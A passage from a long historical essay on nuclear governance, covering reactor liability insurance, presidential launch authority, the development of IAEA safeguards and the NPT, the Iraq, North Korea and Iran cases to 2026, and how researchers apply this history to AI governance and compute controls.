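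Later renewals raised the amounts. Authority to cover new commercial reactors lapsed from the end of 2003 until August 2005, but the lapse had little effect because existing plants stay covered for life. In March 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065, its longest renewal.

Each nuclear power station site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all reactor owners contribute. For each of their reactors, they owe up to about $158 million, plus 5 per cent for legal costs, and pay no more than about $24.7 million a year. With 95 reactors, these contributions and the site's insurance total a little over $16 billion. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurance would pay the first $500 million and owners would owe $100 million per reactor. Collecting that at the yearly maximum would take just over four years, so some victims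 might have to wait.

The property damage in Brookhaven's worst case would be roughly $80 billion in 2026 prices. The total now available for compensation is about 20 per cent of that, compared with 8 per cent in 1957. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if a disaster costs more than the total, but nobody is bound to pay it. Three Mile Island, the most expensive American accident so far, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

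### Who can order a nuclear attack

Congress has still not passed a law that reserves the use of the bomb to the president, although the White House claimed in 1950 that one existed. As civilian custody of the weapons ended, presidents needed another way to enforce the rule that only they could authorize their use, and from 1962 the government fitted many weapons with locks that need a code from higher command.

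A president can consult advisers before ordering a nuclear attack but does not have to. He identifies himself to a military command centre with a code he carries, and chooses from prepared plans. Officers below him have to work in pairs so that none of them can launch a weapon alone, but no such rule applies to the president.

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing in about forty years on the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told the senators that officers must refuse an illegal order, but he could not say exactly what would happen after a refusal.

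Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war that expressly allowed it. They reintroduced it in later Congresses, including in January 2025. Another proposal would require the secretary of defense to confirm that an order is genuine and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. Neither has become law.

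The usual argument for letting the president alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons is speed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and after detection and warning the president might have less than ten minutes to respond. This is a good argument about retaliation, but a president considering a first strike can often wait. The stronger objections to limiting the president's authority to strike first are that American allies count on the possibility of first use, and that an enemy might be about to launch. A bill to limit the president's authority also needs his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

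### Names, functions and what preserved them

The AEC was abolished despite having a statute, a large staff and a powerful committee behind it, because its failures affected people who could sue, vote or stop a power station. The harms of Restricted Data and sole launch authority are harder for anyone outside the government to see or prove. The table lists when a body or rule ended separately from any of its work that continues in 2026.

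| Arrangement | Created | Major revisions | Ended | What remains in 2026 | What preserved it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEC | 1946 | 1954 | 1975 | The name is gone; the NRC licenses and the Department of Energy makes weapons | Bureaucratic interest: staff and laboratories moved to the successors |
| Joint Committee | 1946 | 1951, 1954, 1963 | 1977 | Ordinary committees receive the same information | Secrecy, until other committees claimed the subject; now statute for the duty to inform |
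| Government ownership of fissile material | 1946 | 1954 | 1964, as a general rule | Control by licence | Statute |
| Civilian custody of finished weapons | 1947 | 1951 to 1959 | 1967 | Civilians make weapons but do not hold the finished stockpile | Habit and presidential choice, while they lasted |
| Restricted Data | 1946 | 1954 | None | Name and function | Statute, secrecy and the lack of an appeals court ruling |
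| Reactor safety committee | 1957, in law | 2026 | None | The name, with a narrower function | Statute |
| Price-Anderson | 1957 | 1975, 1988, 2005, 2024 | None | The limit on liability; industry has replaced the government as payer for commercial power stations | Statute and the lack of a rival insurer |
| Sole launch authority | By practice, from 1948 | Advance delegation in the 1950s; coded locks from 1962 | None | Function, with no statute that names it | Habit, secrecy and the president's veto |

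## What became of the IAEA and of controls on the spread of weapons, 1957 to 2026

In 2025 the IAEA's inspectors worked at more than 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about nuclear material in 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency had nothing to inspect when it was founded in 1957, and several of its members did not want that to change.

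### The first rules, 1959 to 1961

In June 1958 India, the Soviet Union and their supporters asked the IAEA's Board of Governors not to set up a safeguards division for the time being, but lost by 17 votes to 6. Japan then volunteered a research reactor that was to run on Canadian uranium. Fischer writes that Canada and Japan wanted to break the deadlock on the Board. The Board argued for several days before approving rules for this one reactor in January 1959. Working out separate rules for every shipment would have been impractical, so the Board drew up general rules and approved them on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition.

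Within the limits of the Statute, the 1961 rules allowed inspection of reactors that produced up to 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors, and of their fuel. The rules did not cover large power reactors, which would make the most plutonium, or the plants that extract it.

A second document, approved that June, set rules for inspectors. A government could reject any inspector by name. It normally got at least a week's notice of who was coming, when, and what they would look at, and it could choose their route and send officials with them. The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a Norwegian reactor that ran at almost no power.

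By then Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan. In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, to extend the rules to reactors of any size.

### The Soviet change of mind and the rules of 1965

In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer considers three explanations for the reversal. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb and then quarrelled with it. Fischer gives most weight to the third explanation, the growth of West Germany's nuclear industry. Only Euratom, to which West Germany belonged, was inspecting that industry, and the Soviet Union wanted another body to inspect it.

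With Soviet support, the Board unanimously approved a new safeguards system in 1965. In 1966 it extended the system to plants that extract plutonium, and in 1968 to fuel factories. The safeguards applied to particular items, such as an imported reactor, a shipment of fuel, or the plutonium made from that fuel.

The United States and Britain began to require their customers to accept IAEA inspectors. Every American customer except Japan objected at first. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and feared that the agency might send nationals of a hostile country, but they needed American fuel. The agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states in June 1964, and by June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32.

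Inspectors still had no access to anything that a country had built itself or bought without conditions. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. Canada had required a promise of peaceful use but no inspection. India called the explosion peaceful, and the agency's agreements banned only military uses. In 1975 the agency therefore got Spain to confirm in writing that Spain's new agreement also ruled out "peaceful" explosives. Later agreements included the ban in their text.

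The agency could lose track of fuel even at a reactor it inspected. While Canada supplied the fuel for a Pakistani power reactor, the agency knew how much was going in. Once Pakistan could make its own, the agency could no longer be sure. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that he could not verify that reactor or a similar one in India, and both governments accepted extra measures the following year.

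### The NPT and the rules of 1971

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1967 Latin American countries, alarmed by the Cuban missile crisis, agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Under the NPT, the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return they could expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

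A committee open to all the agency's members wrote the detailed rules in eight months. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted wide access for inspectors, while West Germany and Japan worried about the effect on their industries. Under the 1971 compromise, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the agency audits them. Inspectors can take their own measurements, but on routine visits they go only to agreed "strategic points" in plants the government has declared. The agency can ask for a special inspection anywhere else if it suspects the accounts are incomplete. It did not use this power at an undeclared site for more than twenty years.

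Euratom's members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the NPT until they knew what inspection would involve. They wanted Euratom to carry out the inspections and the IAEA only to make spot checks. Fischer, who was on the IAEA's staff, writes that this arrangement had no basis in the treaty. The 1973 agreement let both bodies inspect, and IAEA inspectors gained access to most of Western Europe in 1978, fifteen years after the Soviet Union changed its mind.

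### Accounting for plutonium

The agency uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a country would need for its first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of U-235. The figures come from a UN study of the mid-1960s, and many specialists think they are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

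To find out whether a significant quantity is missing, inspectors calculate a balance for each part of a plant:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The answer is rarely zero, because nobody can measure plutonium in a liquid or powder perfectly. In 1967 ten inspectors tested the method at a plant in West Valley, New York, that extracted plutonium from used fuel. They accounted for at least 99.7 per cent of the nuclear material.

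Suppose a plant starts the year with 30 kilograms of plutonium, receives 600, ships 590 and ends with 38. That leaves 2 kilograms unaccounted for. Suppose also that the standard error of the balance is 0.3 per cent of the plutonium received, or 1.8 kilograms. An alarm set at 3 kilograms will go off by mistake about one year in twenty. This year's 2 kilograms does not set it off. If somebody had taken 8 kilograms, the chance that measurement errors would hide the loss would be less than one in 300.

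At a plant ten times as large, the error is 18 kilograms and the alarm must be set at 30. A theft of 8 kilograms would set it off only about one time in nine. Monthly balances would catch a sudden theft, but a patient thief could take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, well within the monthly error of 1.5 kilograms. Even if the errors are independent, adding up the twelve balances gives inspectors slightly less than an even chance of noticing. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals to detect anyone moving material when no inspector is there.

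All of this assumes that inspectors know the plant exists.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the NPT, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor that France had built at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel claimed that Iraq would make plutonium there by surrounding the core with uranium between the agency's twice-yearly inspections. The agency's head of safeguards replied that inspectors and cameras would have detected this, and that inspections would have become much more frequent once France had delivered all the fuel. Fischer agrees that Iraq would probably have been caught, but says that, in hindsight, its government plainly wanted a bomb.

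After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency access to the whole country. That June, Iraqi officials refused to let inspectors into a site, but the inspectors saw lorries leaving with parts of machines that enrich uranium using magnets. The Americans had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it. In September another team seized documents and spent four days in a car park because it would not give them back.

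The inspectors found that Iraq had been working on three methods of enrichment and on an implosion bomb. Thousands of people had taken part. By French and other estimates, such a programme would have cost an industrial country more than $10 billion.

Important parts of Iraq's hidden programme were at Tuwaitha, which the agency had been visiting regularly. The centre had more than 80 buildings besides the declared reactors, fuel stores and pilot fuel plant. Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them, so inspectors on a routine visit had no right to enter, and a high bank of earth hid many of them. The nuclear material accounts did not reveal the programme because it did not use the declared uranium. Inspectors later found that all the bomb-usable uranium that had been under safeguards was untouched.

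The agency had also erred by basing the frequency of its visits to each reactor on the amount of fuel there, although Iraq's reactors together had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Counting the total would have meant at least four visits a year instead of two. In 1995 it emerged that Iraq had planned during the war to seize all this fuel just after an inspection and make a single weapon.

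Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb depend on whether one counts the fissile material or a finished weapon. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, thought it could have had enough fissile material within 12 to 18 months. In April 1992 bomb designers from four nuclear-armed countries reviewed the captured documents and, according to a press report that Fischer cites, put a first crude weapon at least three years away.

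### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

The agency's Director General, Hans Blix, concluded in July 1991 that to find a hidden programme, inspectors needed information about where to look, a right to go there at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. North Korea soon tested whether the agency had all three.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have extracted in a single operation. The agency's laboratory analyses showed that there had been several operations. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two disguised buildings that probably held the waste from this work, and Blix demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

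The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but it could not make the government open its waste stores, and the Security Council only "invited" North Korea to comply. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, while the waste stores stayed closed to inspectors. The deal collapsed after 2002. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

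On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to the rules of 1971. A country that accepts it must report much more, including factories that make parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors can visit these factories and any building on a nuclear site. They can also collect dust and other samples, which a laboratory can test for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. In Iraq, the protocol would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

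Some European governments feared for their commercial secrets, and the committee that drafted the protocol met 55 times. The protocol is voluntary, and even where it applies, inspectors cannot search a country at will. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021.

### Forecasts and results

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There were four then. In 1975 there were seven at most, including India, which had tested one device, and Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991.

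Kennedy gave his figures while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the worst case. The difference between those figures and the outcome therefore does not measure what the treaty achieved.

The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the motives of the countries that joined it. Countries with no interest in a bomb lose little by signing, so members would have few bombs even if the treaty did nothing. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this statistically in 2016 and still found that countries that ratified the NPT were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Such a correction can only account for motives that researchers have some way to measure.

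Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether the treaties changed what states did. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil changed their policies first and accepted full inspection afterwards, so the treaties mostly recorded decisions they had already made. West Germany and Japan are better evidence that the NPT mattered. They bargained for years over inspection before they ratified, which suggests they expected the treaty to affect them.

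American pressure restrained South Korea more than the NPT did. South Korea had already joined the treaty when it arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The treaty allowed such purchases under safeguards, but the United States made South Korea cancel. France cancelled a similar sale to Pakistan, but only after handing over the blueprints.

The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear-armed states, mainly by giving governments some evidence that their neighbours were not building bombs. American alliances and export controls probably helped too, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how much each contributed.

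### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, or ten significant quantities. To reach 90 per cent, Iran would have to raise the ratio of U-235 to U-238 only about sixfold, compared with more than 1,200-fold from natural uranium.

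The agency withdrew its inspectors in late June for their safety. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* describes their return to several undamaged sites by November 2025. But a second war began on 28 February 2026, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) then reported that inspections would go ahead, but they mostly have not. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

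On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. It had put this off three times since finding the violation, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and both have a veto in the council, so little is expected to come of the referral, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

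In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure to verify, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The agency also does not know exactly where one enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

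At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, replied ten days later that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors whether or not the agency condemns the attacks. But Eslami's complaint may appeal to other governments, because the sites that Iran had opened to inspectors were among those bombed.

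The bombing also left the agency less able to track the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors could previously measure. They now believe that more than 200 kilograms of it is at one site, but cannot go and check.

### Arms control in 2026

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and can adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks, was the third in a row to finish without one. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

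The negotiators had already cut much of the draft to try to reach agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the last version no longer mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or North Korea's weapons. It also no longer called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces and expired in February 2026. The NPT remains in force because its members made it permanent in 1995.

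The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. In the mid-1980s there were about 70,000. Most of that reduction followed from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the IAEA had little to do with it.

### Whether the system dates from 1957 or the 1960s

The parts of the system that inspectors use in 2026 come from several different periods.

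| What inspectors depend on | When it began |
| --- | --- |
| The agency, its Board and its right to report to the Security Council | 1957 |
| Support from both superpowers | June 1963 |
| A duty on most countries to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material | 1970 |
| National accounts that the agency audits | 1971 |
| Access to undeclared buildings on nuclear sites | 1997, where a country accepts it |

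For six years after its founding, the agency inspected only a few small reactors. In the eight years after the Soviet Union changed its mind, the agency gained rules for every main type of civilian plant except enrichment, a treaty under which most of the world's countries would accept its inspections, and a standard agreement for them to sign. The Cuban crisis, the Chinese bomb and the growth of West German industry in the 1960s explain these changes better than anything in the Statute.

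When NPT members sign a safeguards agreement, they rely on Thailand's clause of 1956, which lets a country ask for inspection of its own nuclear activities. Without the agency, the treaty's negotiators could have created an inspectorate, as governments did for chemical weapons in the 1990s. But they would have had to settle its membership, voting and powers while also persuading West Germany and Japan to accept its inspectors. The decisions of 1957 therefore probably saved several years, without making the NPT much more likely.

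## What the nuclear case is taken to show about AI, 2015 to 2026

Most countries had no duty to let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear material until the NPT took effect, more than 24 years after Hiroshima. Some people who study AI doubt that governments will get anything close to that long to deal with it, and others doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI at all.

### A century in a decade

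In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They base this on a comparison of growth rates. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training may add another factor of three. These three factors multiply to about 40, though MacAskill and Moorhouse give the more cautious figure of over 30.

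An example with invented numbers shows why the effect could arrive suddenly. Suppose human research effort is 100 units and grows by 4 per cent a year, while AI contributes 1 unit and grows tenfold each year. Total effort rises by 13 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and over 400 per cent in the third.

However, more effort does not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development to speed up much less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

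Other researchers are less sure. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Respondents thought the argument for a rapid, more than tenfold acceleration was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. These medians had changed little since 2016.

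### The nuclear timetable at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. In this timeline, the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy, who thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

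The table applies the same factor of ten to the years after Hiroshima. In the third column, everything speeds up. In the fourth, only the technology speeds up, and governments take as long as they did historically.

| Event | Actual days after Hiroshima | Everything ten times as fast | Only technology ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNAEC first meets | 312 | 31 | 312 |
| Atomic Energy Act | 360 | 36 | 360 |
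| UNAEC votes for the American plan | 511 | 51 | 511 |
| First Soviet test | 1,484 | 148 (about 5 months) | 148 |
| First American hydrogen device | 2,644 | 264 | 264 |
| IAEA Statute in force | 4,375 | 438 (about 14 months) | 4,375 |
| NPT in force | 8,977 | 898 (about 2.5 years) | 8,977 |

In the third column, events happen in the same order as they did historically. In the fourth, the Soviet Union has a bomb and the United States has tested a hydrogen device before Baruch presents his plan, and the technology has advanced by 120 years by the time the IAEA Statute takes effect.

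MacAskill and Moorhouse think an uneven speed-up is the realistic case. They compare it to living through the last century's technological change while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a slow institution, they cite the American regulator, which met to discuss the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. The 1946 Act similarly required a 90-day wait before the AEC could license commercial uses. If technology advanced ten times as fast, that wait would span about two and a half years' worth of progress at the normal pace.

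The fourth column depends on the strong assumption that building speeds up as much as thinking does. But the Soviet project spent most of its four years mining ore and building reactors, and software would not have shortened the time concrete takes to set. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect robots to accelerate industry too, but that is a separate claim.

It also assumes that both countries have the same AI. If the United States alone had it, the Soviet test would still have come on day 1,484, and by then American technology would have advanced by about forty years. Faster progress shortens the leader's advantage in calendar time if everyone shares it, but could make the lead overwhelming if only the leader has it.

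Finally, governments can move faster than the column implies. Stalin set up his atomic committee in two weeks, and Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb 93 days after his advisers reported. A government could have created something like the AEC by decree in 36 days, but Congress could not have heard the scientists, replaced the army's bill and amended the new one in that time.

### What researchers use the analogy for

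Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. The earliest of these about the 1940s is Grace's 2015 study of Szilard's attempts at secrecy. Hatz found that researchers used the analogy in three ways, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

- **As a vocabulary for strategy.** Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. In their scheme, each power holds back from seizing a decisive lead because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Stafford and colleagues combine ideas from arms races and patent races, and find that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
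- **As a warning.** Researchers study failures such as the Baruch Plan to learn what to avoid.
- **As a way to widen the options.** In 1946 the American government seriously proposed handing its atomic plants to an international body. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to argue that comparably radical plans for AI deserve a hearing.

Hatz makes a good case that critics cannot dismiss all this work by listing differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Her review is weaker evidence that the lessons are right. She excluded works that discussed the analogy but made no recommendations for AI, so her sample leans towards people who had found a use for it. She also counts finding that a nuclear policy does not suit AI as a valuable lesson, so almost any result would count in the comparison's favour.

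The same history also supports opposite advice. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from Eisenhower's 1953 speech and concludes that the United States needs clear federal rules for AI. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects human-level AI to follow the path of earlier information technologies and would rather draw lessons from them. The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded in 1945, is still drawing lessons too, most recently in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

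### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority for AI far more capable than people. They wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether projects above a certain size met safety standards. They also argued against trying to stop the technology altogether, since that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a model.

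Hatz collects the usual objections. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software spreads and changes in ways that uranium does not. Private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

A less discussed difficulty is that the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, so an authority for superintelligence would have to inspect the most powerful countries first. Both superpowers joined the IAEA, by contrast, because it would not inspect them, and the NPT later exempted their weapons. If an agency had OpenAI's proposed powers over the leading companies, it would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed in 1946 but never created, than to the IAEA.

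The IAEA's history suggests a more modest proposal, in which the leading countries create an agency to inspect everyone else. This might slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would not cover the companies that worried OpenAI's leaders. The agency would also need time to begin inspections. The IAEA made its first in 1962, five years after it opened.

Whether the nuclear model fits AI may depend on what AI turns out to require. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. He suggests genetic engineering as a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

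### Chips as the new fissile material

The physical assets are mainly advanced computer chips. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of them, and few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Researchers who want to control AI through computing power see this supply chain as the counterpart of uranium mines and enrichment plants.

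*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, partly modelled on the NPT and the IAEA, that could halt the training of any model above a set amount of computation. One commonly suggested ceiling is 10²⁵ operations in a training run. A registry would track chips from factory to data centre, sellers would verify their buyers' identities, and the hardware might block calculations that were too large.

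A fixed ceiling would soon be out of date. If developers need a third as much computation each year for the same performance, then after three years

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}$$

operations produce a model that once needed the full amount. A regulator could lower the ceiling to match, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, with an expert panel and broad tests of what models can do. But the lower the ceiling, the more companies, universities and governments it covers, and the more of them somebody has to inspect.

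Bomb designers also learned to use less material, but they could reduce the amount only so far, and the IAEA still uses figures from the 1960s for how much a first bomb requires. An AI regulator would have to revise its limits far more often.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the parallel altogether. It argues that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few countries can keep from the rest. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips.

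These are good reasons to expect chip controls to leak and weaken. But the article makes nuclear material sound easier to control than it was. Groves relied on his near-monopoly of uranium ore, but uranium proved plentiful, and the Soviet Union found enough for a bomb within a few years. Fissile material was scarce because it was hard to make, and advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. Planners of chip controls should take Groves's mistake seriously, because he too relied on rivals being bad at industry.

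Hatz summarises a passage in which Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for controlling computing power, concede that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. They add that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, which is a more basic problem for the parallel.

### What the Baruch Plan is supposed to teach

In the 2025 RAND report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz's summary, they infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. By contrast, they say the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to limit the spread of weapons. They expect no comparable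 AI agreement until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

The advice to offer a rival something it can accept is sensible, but the historical explanation behind it is incomplete. The order of steps in the American plan did favour the United States, but Stalin's bomb programme predated the plan, and he would probably have refused fairer terms too. A fair proposal might improve the chances of an agreement on AI, but they could still be low.

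Most of the world joined the NPT, which also shows that countries sometimes accept unequal treaties. The hardest countries to persuade to accept one are those that can catch up without it. The Soviet Union was such a country in 1946, and China may be one in AI.

Mutual vulnerability doesn't fully explain the NPT either. In Fischer's account, the Soviet Union began to support inspection in 1963 mainly because of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. If he is right, two AI rivals might agree on how to handle a third country that worries them both before they agree on anything about their own systems.

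The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* treats the Soviet test of 1949 as the moment when the chance of a central authority disappeared, and applies the story to superintelligence. Its author admits not knowing which lessons matter most. The test certainly ended what little chance remained, but the delegates had already had three years to negotiate, so a slower technology would not by itself have led to an agreement.

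### How long a lead would last

Some people hope that a leading AI team could leave much of its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, when it will know more about that system. The team would keep its methods secret and use its lead to work on safety. Ord argues against this from the experience of Los Alamos. According to Hatz, Ord thinks key ideas would leak even with wartime security, so rival teams would stay close behind and the leading team would have little time for safety work.

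Soviet spies got the bomb design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a copy. The American lead came from factories rather than secrets. An AI company whose advantage lay in its data centres might likewise keep some of that advantage after a leak. If its advantage lay mainly in methods, Ord's warning would apply fully.

Faster progress would also shrink a four-year lead to about five months at ten times the pace, leaving people very little time for research. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems could do a huge amount of useful work in even a few months of such a period. The plan would then depend on whether anybody can trust the systems' work on their own safety.

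### Differences that affect the timing

Almost everyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons recognizes that the two differ. For a study of institutions, the most important differences are those that affect how long governments have to act or what will make them act.

**Private ownership.** After the war Congress had to decide who would run the government's bomb plants. AI companies, by contrast, can carry on without any action by a legislature, and new rules would have to take something from them. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites a Stanford University count of dozens of significant machine-learning models from 2022, all but three of which came from industry. He adds that in 2021 Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the US government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI, about $1.5 billion.

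Private ownership also spreads out AI development. Klyman and Piliero (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) count tens of firms across several countries, and think governments should focus on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to tightly restrict the technology.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone who steals or downloads it can make unlimited copies and run it on far less hardware than the training took. A rule adopted after the file is public comes too late for that model. Nuclear exports could also be hard to take back, as Canada found when India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 test. But nobody can copy a reactor the way they can copy a file, and India needed years to make the plutonium.

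**Evidence of danger.** Several works that Hatz reviews contrast today's disagreement about AI with a common understanding after Hiroshima. In 1945 people agreed that the bomb could destroy a city, but not on what to do about it. Groves, Szilard and Stalin drew quite different conclusions from the same explosion. The lack of a comparable shock probably slows AI legislation. It does less to explain why an international agreement would be harder to reach, since the shock of Hiroshima did not produce one in 1946.

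**Verification.** A nuclear test is hard to hide. Truman announced the first Soviet test 25 days after it happened, having learned of it without inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments can check nuclear developments from outside more easily than AI developments, and can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. Baker, whose 2023 paper Hatz summarises, is more hopeful about AI. He thinks checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if the checks concentrated on chips and researchers prepared the methods in advance. The second condition is hard to meet. The IAEA waited 40 years for routine access to undeclared buildings on nuclear sites, and then got it only in countries that agreed.

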